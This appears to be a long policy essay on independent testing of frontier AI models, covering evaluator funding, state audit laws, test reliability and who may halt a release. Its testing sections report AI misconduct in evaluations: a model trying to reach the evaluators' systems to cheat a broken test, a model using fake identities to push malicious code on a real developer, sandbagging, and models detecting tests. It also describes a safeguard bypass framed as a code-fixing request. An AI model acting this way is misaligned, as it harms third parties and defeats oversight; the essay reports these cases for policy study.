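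Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it considered both near misses and increased its spending on security. An organisation that held several developers' secrets on its own computers would be a very attractive target.

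The safeguards keep most of the sensitive material inside the companies. METR's team at Anthropic works on Anthropic's hardware under binding agreements. During the review of OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on site using OpenAI devices that never left the premises. A break-in at METR's own offices would therefore expose much less. Evaluators can still remember what they saw, but so can employees, who outnumber them and sometimes leave for rivals.

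Anthropic also separates its six evaluators from the rest of METR, including METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but limits the evaluation. If the team found that Anthropic's training had taught a model to hide its mistakes, it might not be able to ask METR colleagues who study OpenAI's models whether they had seen the same thing.

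## Who should choose and pay the evaluators

METR refuses payment from the developers it assesses, because an assessor paid by the company it judges has a reason to please it. Suppose Larkspur pays an audit firm $3 million a year, a tenth of the firm's income. If the firm reports that L5 fakes its results, Larkspur can hire a different firm next year, and other developers may avoid this one. The firm knows this, so Larkspur never has to ask for a favourable report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the auditor's worry to CNBC (2026) as "Is my business going to dry up?"

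Who chooses the assessor matters as much as who pays. If a public fund paid the audit firm but Larkspur picked it, firms would still compete to be the one Larkspur liked best.

### Where the money could come from

The simplest arrangement is for the company to pay. Under OpenAI's blueprint, each developer would hire its own auditor for yearly audits. The White House Accord leaves each signatory to find an auditor and, presumably, pay for it. Anthropic is also paying for staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models will behave in line with human values. Anthropic said it would fund this work directly because it was urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", CNBC reported.

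Hassabis's framework and Google's earlier proposal are both based on a pooled levy. Developers pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators, so no single company can cut off an evaluator it dislikes. But with so few developers paying in, they could still act together to put financial pressure on the fund.

Under OpenAI's plan, the government would pay for CAISI's tests. This removes the developer's financial influence over the tester but gives politicians that influence instead. Anthropic's June framework suggests paying its evaluators with either government money or a pooled fund, and states no preference.

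Philanthropy pays for much of the work now, but none of the main proposals would rely on it permanently. METR can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies or from anyone giving at those employees' direction. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from the foundation Coefficient Giving to Epoch, a research group that measures AI capabilities. A foundation that worries about AI may prefer evaluators who share its worries, a bias in the opposite direction from a company's. Congress also can hardly require testing if the testers depend on donations.

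Insurers would be a fifth source, though none of the main proposals uses them. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it wants an accurate report. This is why American insurers have inspected the boilers they cover since the nineteenth century. Insurance could work for harms like the Hugging Face break-in, where one company might claim against another. It would work less well for a catastrophe, because the insurer doesn't pay for losses above the policy limit and has no past claims of that kind to help it set a price.

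### The experiment in Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when an auditor no longer depends on the company it audits, though with factories rather than AI developers. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plant hired and paid an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the regulator. The safeguards on paper were that auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports.

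Nobody trusted the audit results, and the regulator barely looked at the reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, although the researchers estimated that a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

The sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to submit this kind of audit, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly placed about half of them, 233 plants, under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

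1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

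Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. About 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. For particles in smoke, the auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59%. The auditors also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, when only 19% were really in that range. They probably invented those reports to make plants look compliant without raising suspicion.

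Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain the result. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still put 39% of plants just under the limit for smoke particles, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings.

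The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre. The limit at the time was 30 milligrams per litre, and plants discharging without further treatment averaged 191.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was only slightly over.

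The finding on pollution is less secure than the one on honesty. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and the estimated effect shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine, such as the plants' long records of violations. They also tentatively estimate that the reform brought benefits of $7,300 per plant for a cost of $1,300.

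The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. The auditors' pollution figures jumped at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, so that change probably had its own effect. The researchers expected the others to work only in combination. Without repeat visits, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers.

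### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's auditors were certified and could lose their certification, but that did not keep them honest while the plants they audited chose and paid them. This is a reason to doubt an AI law that relies mainly on qualifications and codes of conduct. Duflo and colleagues think all markets for third-party audits share this conflict of interest, although they warn that their results may not apply to other industries.

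Repeat checks are harder to apply to AI. Two people who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, and some questions about AI can be checked the same way. A second team could rerun a hacking test on the same saved version of L5, or check whether Larkspur's staff reviewed the alerts that its framework says they review. But a repeat check can't settle whether L5 would deceive its developers if it had the chance, because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure that. Paying evaluators for accuracy on such a question would be risky, since it would reward them for agreeing with the second team even if that team was wrong.

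Random assignment also suits a large market better than a small one. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked at the Gujarat plants. Frontier AI has only a few developers and a few evaluators able to assess them, and it can take an evaluator months to understand how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where auditors need time to learn a client's business, a regulator could assign them for longer than a year. A three-year assignment, for example, would let METR's successors at Anthropic learn the company's systems without worrying about renewal every few months.

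Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants by cutting off their electricity. Without that threat, more honest reports would probably have changed little. The White House Accord has no such penalties, so an honest auditor might report a problem more accurately and the company might still ignore it.

The largest difference is access. A Gujarat auditor could measure what came out of a plant's chimney and drains with ordinary equipment, but an AI evaluator needs the developer's permission. Anthropic or OpenAI could deny METR access after a damaging report, and a central fund wouldn't prevent that.

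### Credit ratings before 2008

The best-known failure of evaluators paid by the companies they evaluate was in finance. Before the 2008 crisis, banks turned home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. A bank that expected a poor grade from one agency could go to another. Between 2000 and 2007, the agency Moody's gave its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities. It later downgraded 83% of those it gave that grade in 2006.

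In its 2011 report, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, called the credit rating agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". It attributed those failures partly to pressure from the firms that paid for the ratings, the drive for market share, faulty computer models and a lack of meaningful public oversight. Four of the ten commissioners dissented, but three of them also counted failures in credit rating among the essential causes of the crisis.

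Since the agencies' models were also faulty, some of the inaccurate ratings may have been honest mistakes. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite suggest that money also played a part. One found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team handling the business side. The other compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with an agency paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

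Reforms in finance have mostly let companies keep choosing and paying the firms that evaluate them. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress created a private nonprofit to oversee, investigate and fine the auditors of public companies. Three former heads of the SEC wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

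### How small the evaluation sector is

Any scheme that assigns evaluators needs enough of them. METR said in August that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, according to CNBC, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. The figures aren't quite comparable, because donors may pay their commitments over several years, but the growth is still remarkable.

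METR nevertheless has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and its work covers at least four developers. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs $1 million a year, so $71 million would pay 71 engineers for one year. The leading developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars.

Commercial evaluators are growing too. Vals AI, which tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, went from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced $40 million in new funding in August. Large firms such as Accenture could supply many more people, though they may also want other business from the developers.

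Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the sector is "not robust enough right now". Venkatasubramanian says the sector needs a viable business model, and that an evaluator isn't truly independent unless it is financially independent. Both criticisms are right about the present, but they call for different remedies, because more money from developers would enlarge the sector but also make it more dependent on them.

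Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, expects evaluators that rely on AI companies for revenue to be tempted to "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom wants the government to license evaluators as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) and helped draft the part of the FRONTIER Act that would do so. OpenAI supports that part of the bill. Licensing would let the government punish a lax evaluator, but wouldn't by itself stop AI companies from hiring their own evaluators.

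### Illinois: compulsory audits from 2028

Illinois has gone further than any other state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must have an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028.

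The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own safety framework, and assesses its internal controls. It doesn't have to test the models. Failing to have the audit can cost a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Larkspur, which has revenue of $20 billion a year, takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes.

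The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make any payment depend on the results. These rules would stop Larkspur from offering a bonus for a favorable report, but not from replacing an auditor that wrote an unfavorable one, which was the main problem in Gujarat.

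The auditor must see the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, and must disclose its own conflicts of interest in its report. But the developer decides what to redact from the report, then publishes the redacted copy and sends it to the state. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. Legislators may have expected officials to obtain some full reports anyway, because the law makes any that the state holds exempt from public-records requests. Without the full report, the state would find it hard to tell a careful audit from a lenient one.

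### California: designated assessors and registered auditors

California has instead chosen to regulate the assessors without requiring frontier developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, as CIO Dive reported. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills, although Lehane would prefer federal rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information.

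SB 813 creates a state version of Fathom's IVOs. By 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or ending their designation. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but its pay can't depend on the result, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It must also be free of the company's control and report changes in its funding every year.

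No company has to use an IVO. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, says he created a "voluntary flexible framework". According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have set up a state commission to write two levels of safety standards. The final law still gives developers one reason to seek an assessment. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider an audit that followed a recognised standard, though the audit doesn't settle the case. This provision also gives developers another reason to want a lenient auditor.

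AB 1405 deals with conflicts of interest in more detail. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out audits of whether a company's AI controls comply with state law must register first. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't check their own work, and nobody who held a relevant job at a company in the past 12 months can help audit it. Individual auditors can't seek a job with a company while auditing it.

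Earlier drafts also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law omits this ban, so an auditor could approve Larkspur's controls and apply for a job there days later. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead of the law's.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a frontier developer use an assessor? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
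| Who chooses the assessor | The developer | The developer | The developer, from registered auditors |
| May the developer pay? | Yes | Yes, at market rates | Yes, if the pay is reasonable |
| Pay that depends on results | Banned | Banned | Not named, but a general independence rule applies |
| Other financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | The assessor must manage conflicts and stay free of the company's control | Banned if they would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
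| Moving between the two | No specific rule | No specific rule | 12-month gap for former employees in relevant jobs; no job-seeking during the audit |
| Action against a bad assessor | No specific procedure | The state can suspend it or end its designation | The state can remove it from the register |

The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" because the field has no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, according to Citizen Portal. The objection has some merit, since a register could make a poor auditor look respectable even though the state must say that registration isn't an endorsement. But a register also gives the public a place to report misconduct and gives the state a starting point for writing better standards. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost of running an earlier version at $5 million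 to $10 million a year.

Under all three laws, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, and none requires anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's checks. Illinois could change this most easily because its emergency management agency can already charge large developers a shared fee to cover the cost of administering the law. Legislators could let the agency pay auditors from this fee, assign one to each developer for several years, and send a second auditor to recheck part of the work. Rechecking should be practical because these audits mostly concern records and procedures, not what a model might do in future. The agency would need the full reports and staff who could judge them, and Illinois has until the audit requirement begins in January 2028 to arrange both.

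## Whether the tests are reliable enough to decide a release

Illinois's auditors will mostly check records and procedures. A law that made release depend on passing a test would require a judgment on whether L5 itself is safe, and opponents of such a law say the science isn't ready. Andrew Strait, who recently left the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), said that AI, unlike restaurants, finance or aviation, has no universal standards for safety testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026).

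If the measurements are weak, a legal pass or fail could make a guess binding. A statute that named today's tests would keep them in force even after they no longer suited newer models. Customers and courts could also mistake an official pass for proof that a model was safe.

The reply is that developers already use the same tests to decide releases, and they have a product to sell. In September, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It held this judgment "with some uncertainty" and released the model, with stricter safeguards on the public version. It reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that conclusion but doubted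 that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

Developers also choose which outside groups test their models. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Two months later, Anthropic chose to have AISI test Mythos 5.2.

The reply is right that weak tests are no reason to leave the decision with developers, whose own tests are imperfect too. But it doesn't show that the tests are good enough to support a legal decision. A company can weigh a doubtful result against everything else it knows and change its mind later, whereas a regulator has to give reasons that will hold up if challenged. The concern about writing specific tests into law is easier to answer, because Congress could name the risks and let an expert body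 update the tests, as Hassabis proposes.

### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

A test shows what a model did with the tools, instructions and time the testers gave it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because somebody with better tools or more computing power may get more out of it. Limited access to the model makes this problem worse.

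In its hacking tests, for example, AISI limited each attempt at one set of tasks to 2.5 million tokens so it could compare models fairly. It has used up to 100 million in other experiments and expects larger budgets to raise scores, particularly for the newest models, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). A well-funded criminal group wouldn't keep to the limit. If Larkspur's testers had given L5 a small token budget, it might have failed to break into the mock network and looked harmless.

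Models can also underperform deliberately, and sometimes the test is broken. AISI once misconfigured a hacking test, which made it impossible to solve. A model being tested tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to gain access to AISI's evaluation systems. Anyone who looked only at the score would have seen a failure and missed the cheating attempt, which was the most worrying thing the model did.

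### Tests that models outgrow

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are mock networks for practising attacks. One range requires a 32-step attack that would take human experts about 20 hours. By May 2026, a new version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for an earlier version, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The new version was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, a simulated industrial control system.

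On AISI's shorter tasks, the best models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer put a useful upper limit on their ability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months. It shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and two models then substantially exceeded the new trend. If Congress had set a pass mark in November, it would have been out of date by May.

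AISI is building harder ranges with active defences. But difficult tests take a long time to run, so testers often make only a few attempts, and luck can strongly affect the results. If the two models were equally capable, chance alone would give the newer one at least six of the nine successes on the 32-step attack almost one time in five.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with customers, or it may behave worse because it treats nothing in the test as real.

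According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. This doesn't mean the model acted on the possibility, but Anthropic itself says the model's suspicions make its real-world behaviour harder to predict, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, so testers may find it harder to tell what a model suspects.

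Models are also fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than its predecessors.

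The evidence on how models' behaviour changes when they suspect a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots in hazardous situations. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of its other runs. This suggests that tests make models look safer than they are, though the most obvious hazards may also be the ones that look most like tests. In one run, the model reasoned that the right answer in a test might be to refuse an instruction to pour something, but then poured it anyway.

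OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports the opposite pattern. Models that often reason about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models even though they did not accurately predict how often a model would misbehave.

A regulator would want to know how large this error is for the model under review. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's automated audit found signs of test awareness shaping a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether test awareness made those choices better or worse. A standard correction is unlikely to work. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*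 (2026) compared several measures of test awareness across 37 open models and found that only 1 of the 15 correlations between them was statistically significant.

A model's bad behaviour in a test still matters if the model suspects it is being tested. AISI ran 122 attempts at hacking tests with seven models over four days in July. During one attempt, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities and pressured a real software developer to accept malicious code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. It had reasoned that the developer was part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in cases where it said, if they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour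 as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation.

### The trial with 153 novices

Even an accurate score may not predict harm. Leading models outperform experts on some written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners in a real laboratory.

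They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

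The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that gap narrowly missed significance. They also tended to get further through tasks they didn't finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

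So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. The trial therefore shows only that the models probably didn't help beginners enormously, not that they were useless. Participants may also have used the models badly. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image to them, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

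The companies' Frontier Model Forum was one of two funders with a seat on the trial's advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, and today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025. The trial is still good evidence that a regulator who relied on written biology tests in 2025 would have overestimated the danger from beginners, but it doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with the same models.

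### What a tester could establish in 30 days

Hassabis's plan and the June executive order both give testers up to 30 days. That is long enough to find many serious problems, since AISI's 122 attempts took only four days. It may also be long enough to break a model's safeguards. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government summary from December 2025, reports that AISI had found some way around the safeguards of every system it tested. Between two generations of models, the time its testers needed to find a general bypass rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. Another improvement of that size would raise seven hours to 280, or 35 working days for one tester. A regulator could then conclude less from a failure to find a bypass in 30 days than it can now.

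Rare misbehaviour is harder to find. Suppose L5 deceives its user in one task out of 10,000. A tester who ran 1,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of seeing no deception. If Larkspur's customers gave L5 a million tasks a day, it would deceive its user in about 100 of them.

Thirty days is also too short for a trial like Hong's, which took eight weeks in the laboratory and was published six months later. By then, developers had released newer models.

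Testers would also have little time between models. In June, OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing new ones every four to six weeks, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*. Not every release would need a full evaluation, but a body that tested several developers' models would need several teams. It would do better to start testing during training, on saved versions of the model, and use the last 30 days to check the final version and its safeguards. The final check would still matter because Mythos Preview got noticeably better at hacking between versions.

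### A fixed threshold or a safety case

Despite this uncertainty, a regulator could set a fixed capability threshold and refuse or restrict any model that reaches it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds in their own frameworks to trigger stronger safeguards, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes. OpenAI has also proposed a related idea, a perplexity limit.

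A threshold is predictable and hard for even a persuasive company to argue around. But it lets through models whose abilities the testers failed to draw out. It can also miss a specialised system, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns may be dangerous in one area despite poor scores on general tests. It also stops models that score highly but do little harm, either because the test exaggerates the danger or the safeguards work.

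The alternative is a safety case, which moves the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer, who has to argue that its model is safe enough. A safety case can also cover safeguards and doubts that a single score would leave out. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) takes roughly this form. Its chapter on misalignment makes eight main claims and lists limitations, including that test awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

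A safety case can fail because a premise is wrong or because nobody thought of a particular danger. Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The company reasoned that a model would need both an understanding of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human to do this, and the company's tests indicated that Gemini fell short on at least one.

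*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers, who each spent about a day a week for three months on the safety case. They praised its clarity, but it didn't define "severe harm". They also couldn't tell whether it covered a few internal teams or all of Google, or whether it had played any part in the decision to release the model.

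The reviewers also challenged the premise about stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and nobody had needed to hide anything. Their other main example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because it falls below their own threshold for severe harm, $1 billion in losses. Both were accidents, so they don't prove that a saboteur could do the same. But they show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls, which is enough to put the burden of proof back on Google DeepMind.

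A lenient reviewer might have accepted the case because it was well written. A very strict one might never approve any model, since no developer can yet prove that its model would behave well when nothing indicates that it is being monitored. So using safety cases instead of thresholds makes the outcome depend heavily on the reviewer rather than the test. It seems best to use a low threshold to decide which models need a safety case, and to have outsiders test the case's main premises. A wrong score would then mean extra paperwork for the developer of a harmless model, rather than a blocked release.

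### Disclosure, delay or refusal

The tests are much better at showing that a danger exists than that it doesn't. If L5 breaks into a defended network, that shows it can, but if it fails, the testers may not have tried hard enough.

The tests are good enough for compulsory disclosure now. Testers should publish their tools, budget and number of attempts, and whether the model seemed to suspect a test, but leave out details that would help an attacker. Readers could then judge how much to trust a reassuring result, and a mistake would be fairly easy to correct.

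The tests can also justify a delay when testers have found a specific danger and need time to learn whether the safeguards contain it. For L5, that would mean waiting from day 31 to day 51. A mistaken delay would cost Larkspur about three weeks of sales of one model, but if L5 were released and someone used it against hospitals, the harm could be impossible to undo. The delay needs a time limit and a stated question for testers to answer, or weak evidence could keep a model off the market indefinitely.

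Refusing a release needs much stronger evidence. The tests could justify a refusal if testers got past a model's safeguards and showed that it gives serious help with a catastrophic attack, a second team repeated both results, and the developer couldn't fix the problem. A high benchmark score alone isn't yet enough, nor is an estimate of how a model might behave when it isn't being watched. The tests also can't certify that a model is safe. A pass should mean only that named testers, with a stated amount of effort, found no reason to stop the release.

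## Who should have the power to stop a model

Suppose L5's testers got past its safeguards, showed that it gives serious help with an attack on hospitals, and had a second team repeat both results. Larkspur says it can fix the problem in a week. Somebody has to decide whether to believe that, and it could be Larkspur itself, an industry body, a government agency, a judge or the president.

### Five possible deciders

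Larkspur knows L5 better than anyone and could switch it off within the hour, without first having to prove anything. Developers do sometimes hold back, as when Anthropic delayed training its next model this autumn and OpenAI paused training its most capable ones. But a developer that stops alone falls behind those that continue. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, called this a "collective action problem" in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, and he doubts that self-regulation can overcome it. Larkspur would also be judging its own product days before a launch.

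An industry body could hold every member to the same rule, so caution would put Larkspur at less of a disadvantage. It could pay for good experts, and the president couldn't fire its board. But Larkspur's rivals would help decide whether Larkspur can sell its best product. They might block a safe model for commercial reasons, or approve a dangerous one in the hope that Larkspur would do the same for them. Competitors who agree to keep a product off the market may also break antitrust law. An industry body with this power would therefore need a statute and a government supervisor, and SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, has neither.

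An agency can use classified evidence, publish its criteria in advance and answer to Congress for its decisions. But it would tend to be too strict, because its officials may have to explain themselves at a congressional hearing if they let a dangerous model through, while hardly anyone will notice if a needless delay holds up medical research. A president who wanted leniency could push the agency the other way by threatening to dismiss its head.

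The president can't dismiss a federal judge, and a judge has to give reasons. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day the government asks for one, even before hearing from the other side. The order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. But judges can only rule on cases that somebody brings. Under Anthropic's October draft bill, only the Commerce Department could bring one, so an administration could protect a favoured developer by not bringing a case.

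A president with the power to stop a model could draw on every agency at once and act within hours, and voters could hold the president responsible for the result. But this arrangement is also the most open to favouritism. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November amid a scandal, Trump personally lobbied the board, which then reinstated him. Trump also sees the AI industry as an engine of the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A president with such interests might spare a dangerous model or punish a company that had criticised the White House.

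### How the government stopped Anthropic's models in June

The main evidence on presidential discretion comes from June 2026, when the government stopped two models even though Congress had never specifically given it the power to do so.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 around 9 June. Fable 5 was the company's first Mythos-class model for the general public, and it had a safeguard to stop people from using it to find software flaws for cyberattacks. Amazon researchers got around the safeguard by asking the model to fix the flaws in some code. The model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so a request from an honest programmer can look just like one from an attacker.

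On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei. According to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of both models and to keep all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The administration said it feared that the intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia would use the models for cyberattacks.

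Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone, so American customers lost them too. It then negotiated with officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Both models were back on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

Anthropic disputed the evidence from the start, saying the bypass had exposed only "minor" flaws that other public models could also find. If that is true, the order singled out one company for an ability its competitors also sold. Outsiders couldn't easily tell who was right, because the government had not published a standard for how serious a bypass must be to justify an order.

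Export controls were also an odd tool for the problem. They make sense against foreign spies, but an American criminal could have used the same bypass, and the order as written would have let that criminal keep access. It stopped domestic misuse only because Anthropic couldn't block foreigners without also blocking Americans.

The same month, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Outsiders had even less to examine than in the Anthropic case, because OpenAI agreed to a request and there was no order to challenge. OpenAI may have thought the request was sensible, but companies are also likely to take requests seriously from an administration that is willing to shut down another company's products.

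### What the two cases say about discretion

Anthropic argued that its own case showed why officials need the legal power to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". It said the action in its case met none of those criteria, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone could halt all new frontier models. OpenAI likewise complained in July about undergoing federal tests before the government had finished writing the rules.

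Ten days before the letter, Trump's executive order had ruled out creating a mandatory licence for AI models. Yet the administration "has moved to do exactly that", Bloomberg's reporters wrote in *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (Insurance Journal, 2026). In October, Lawfare similarly called the result a de facto licensing system.

The case also gives some support to people who prefer discretion. Officials acted about three days after the launch, on a problem that no rule covered. None of the developers' June and July proposals would have let the government act that fast. That speed would have been very valuable if the bypass had been as dangerous as officials feared.

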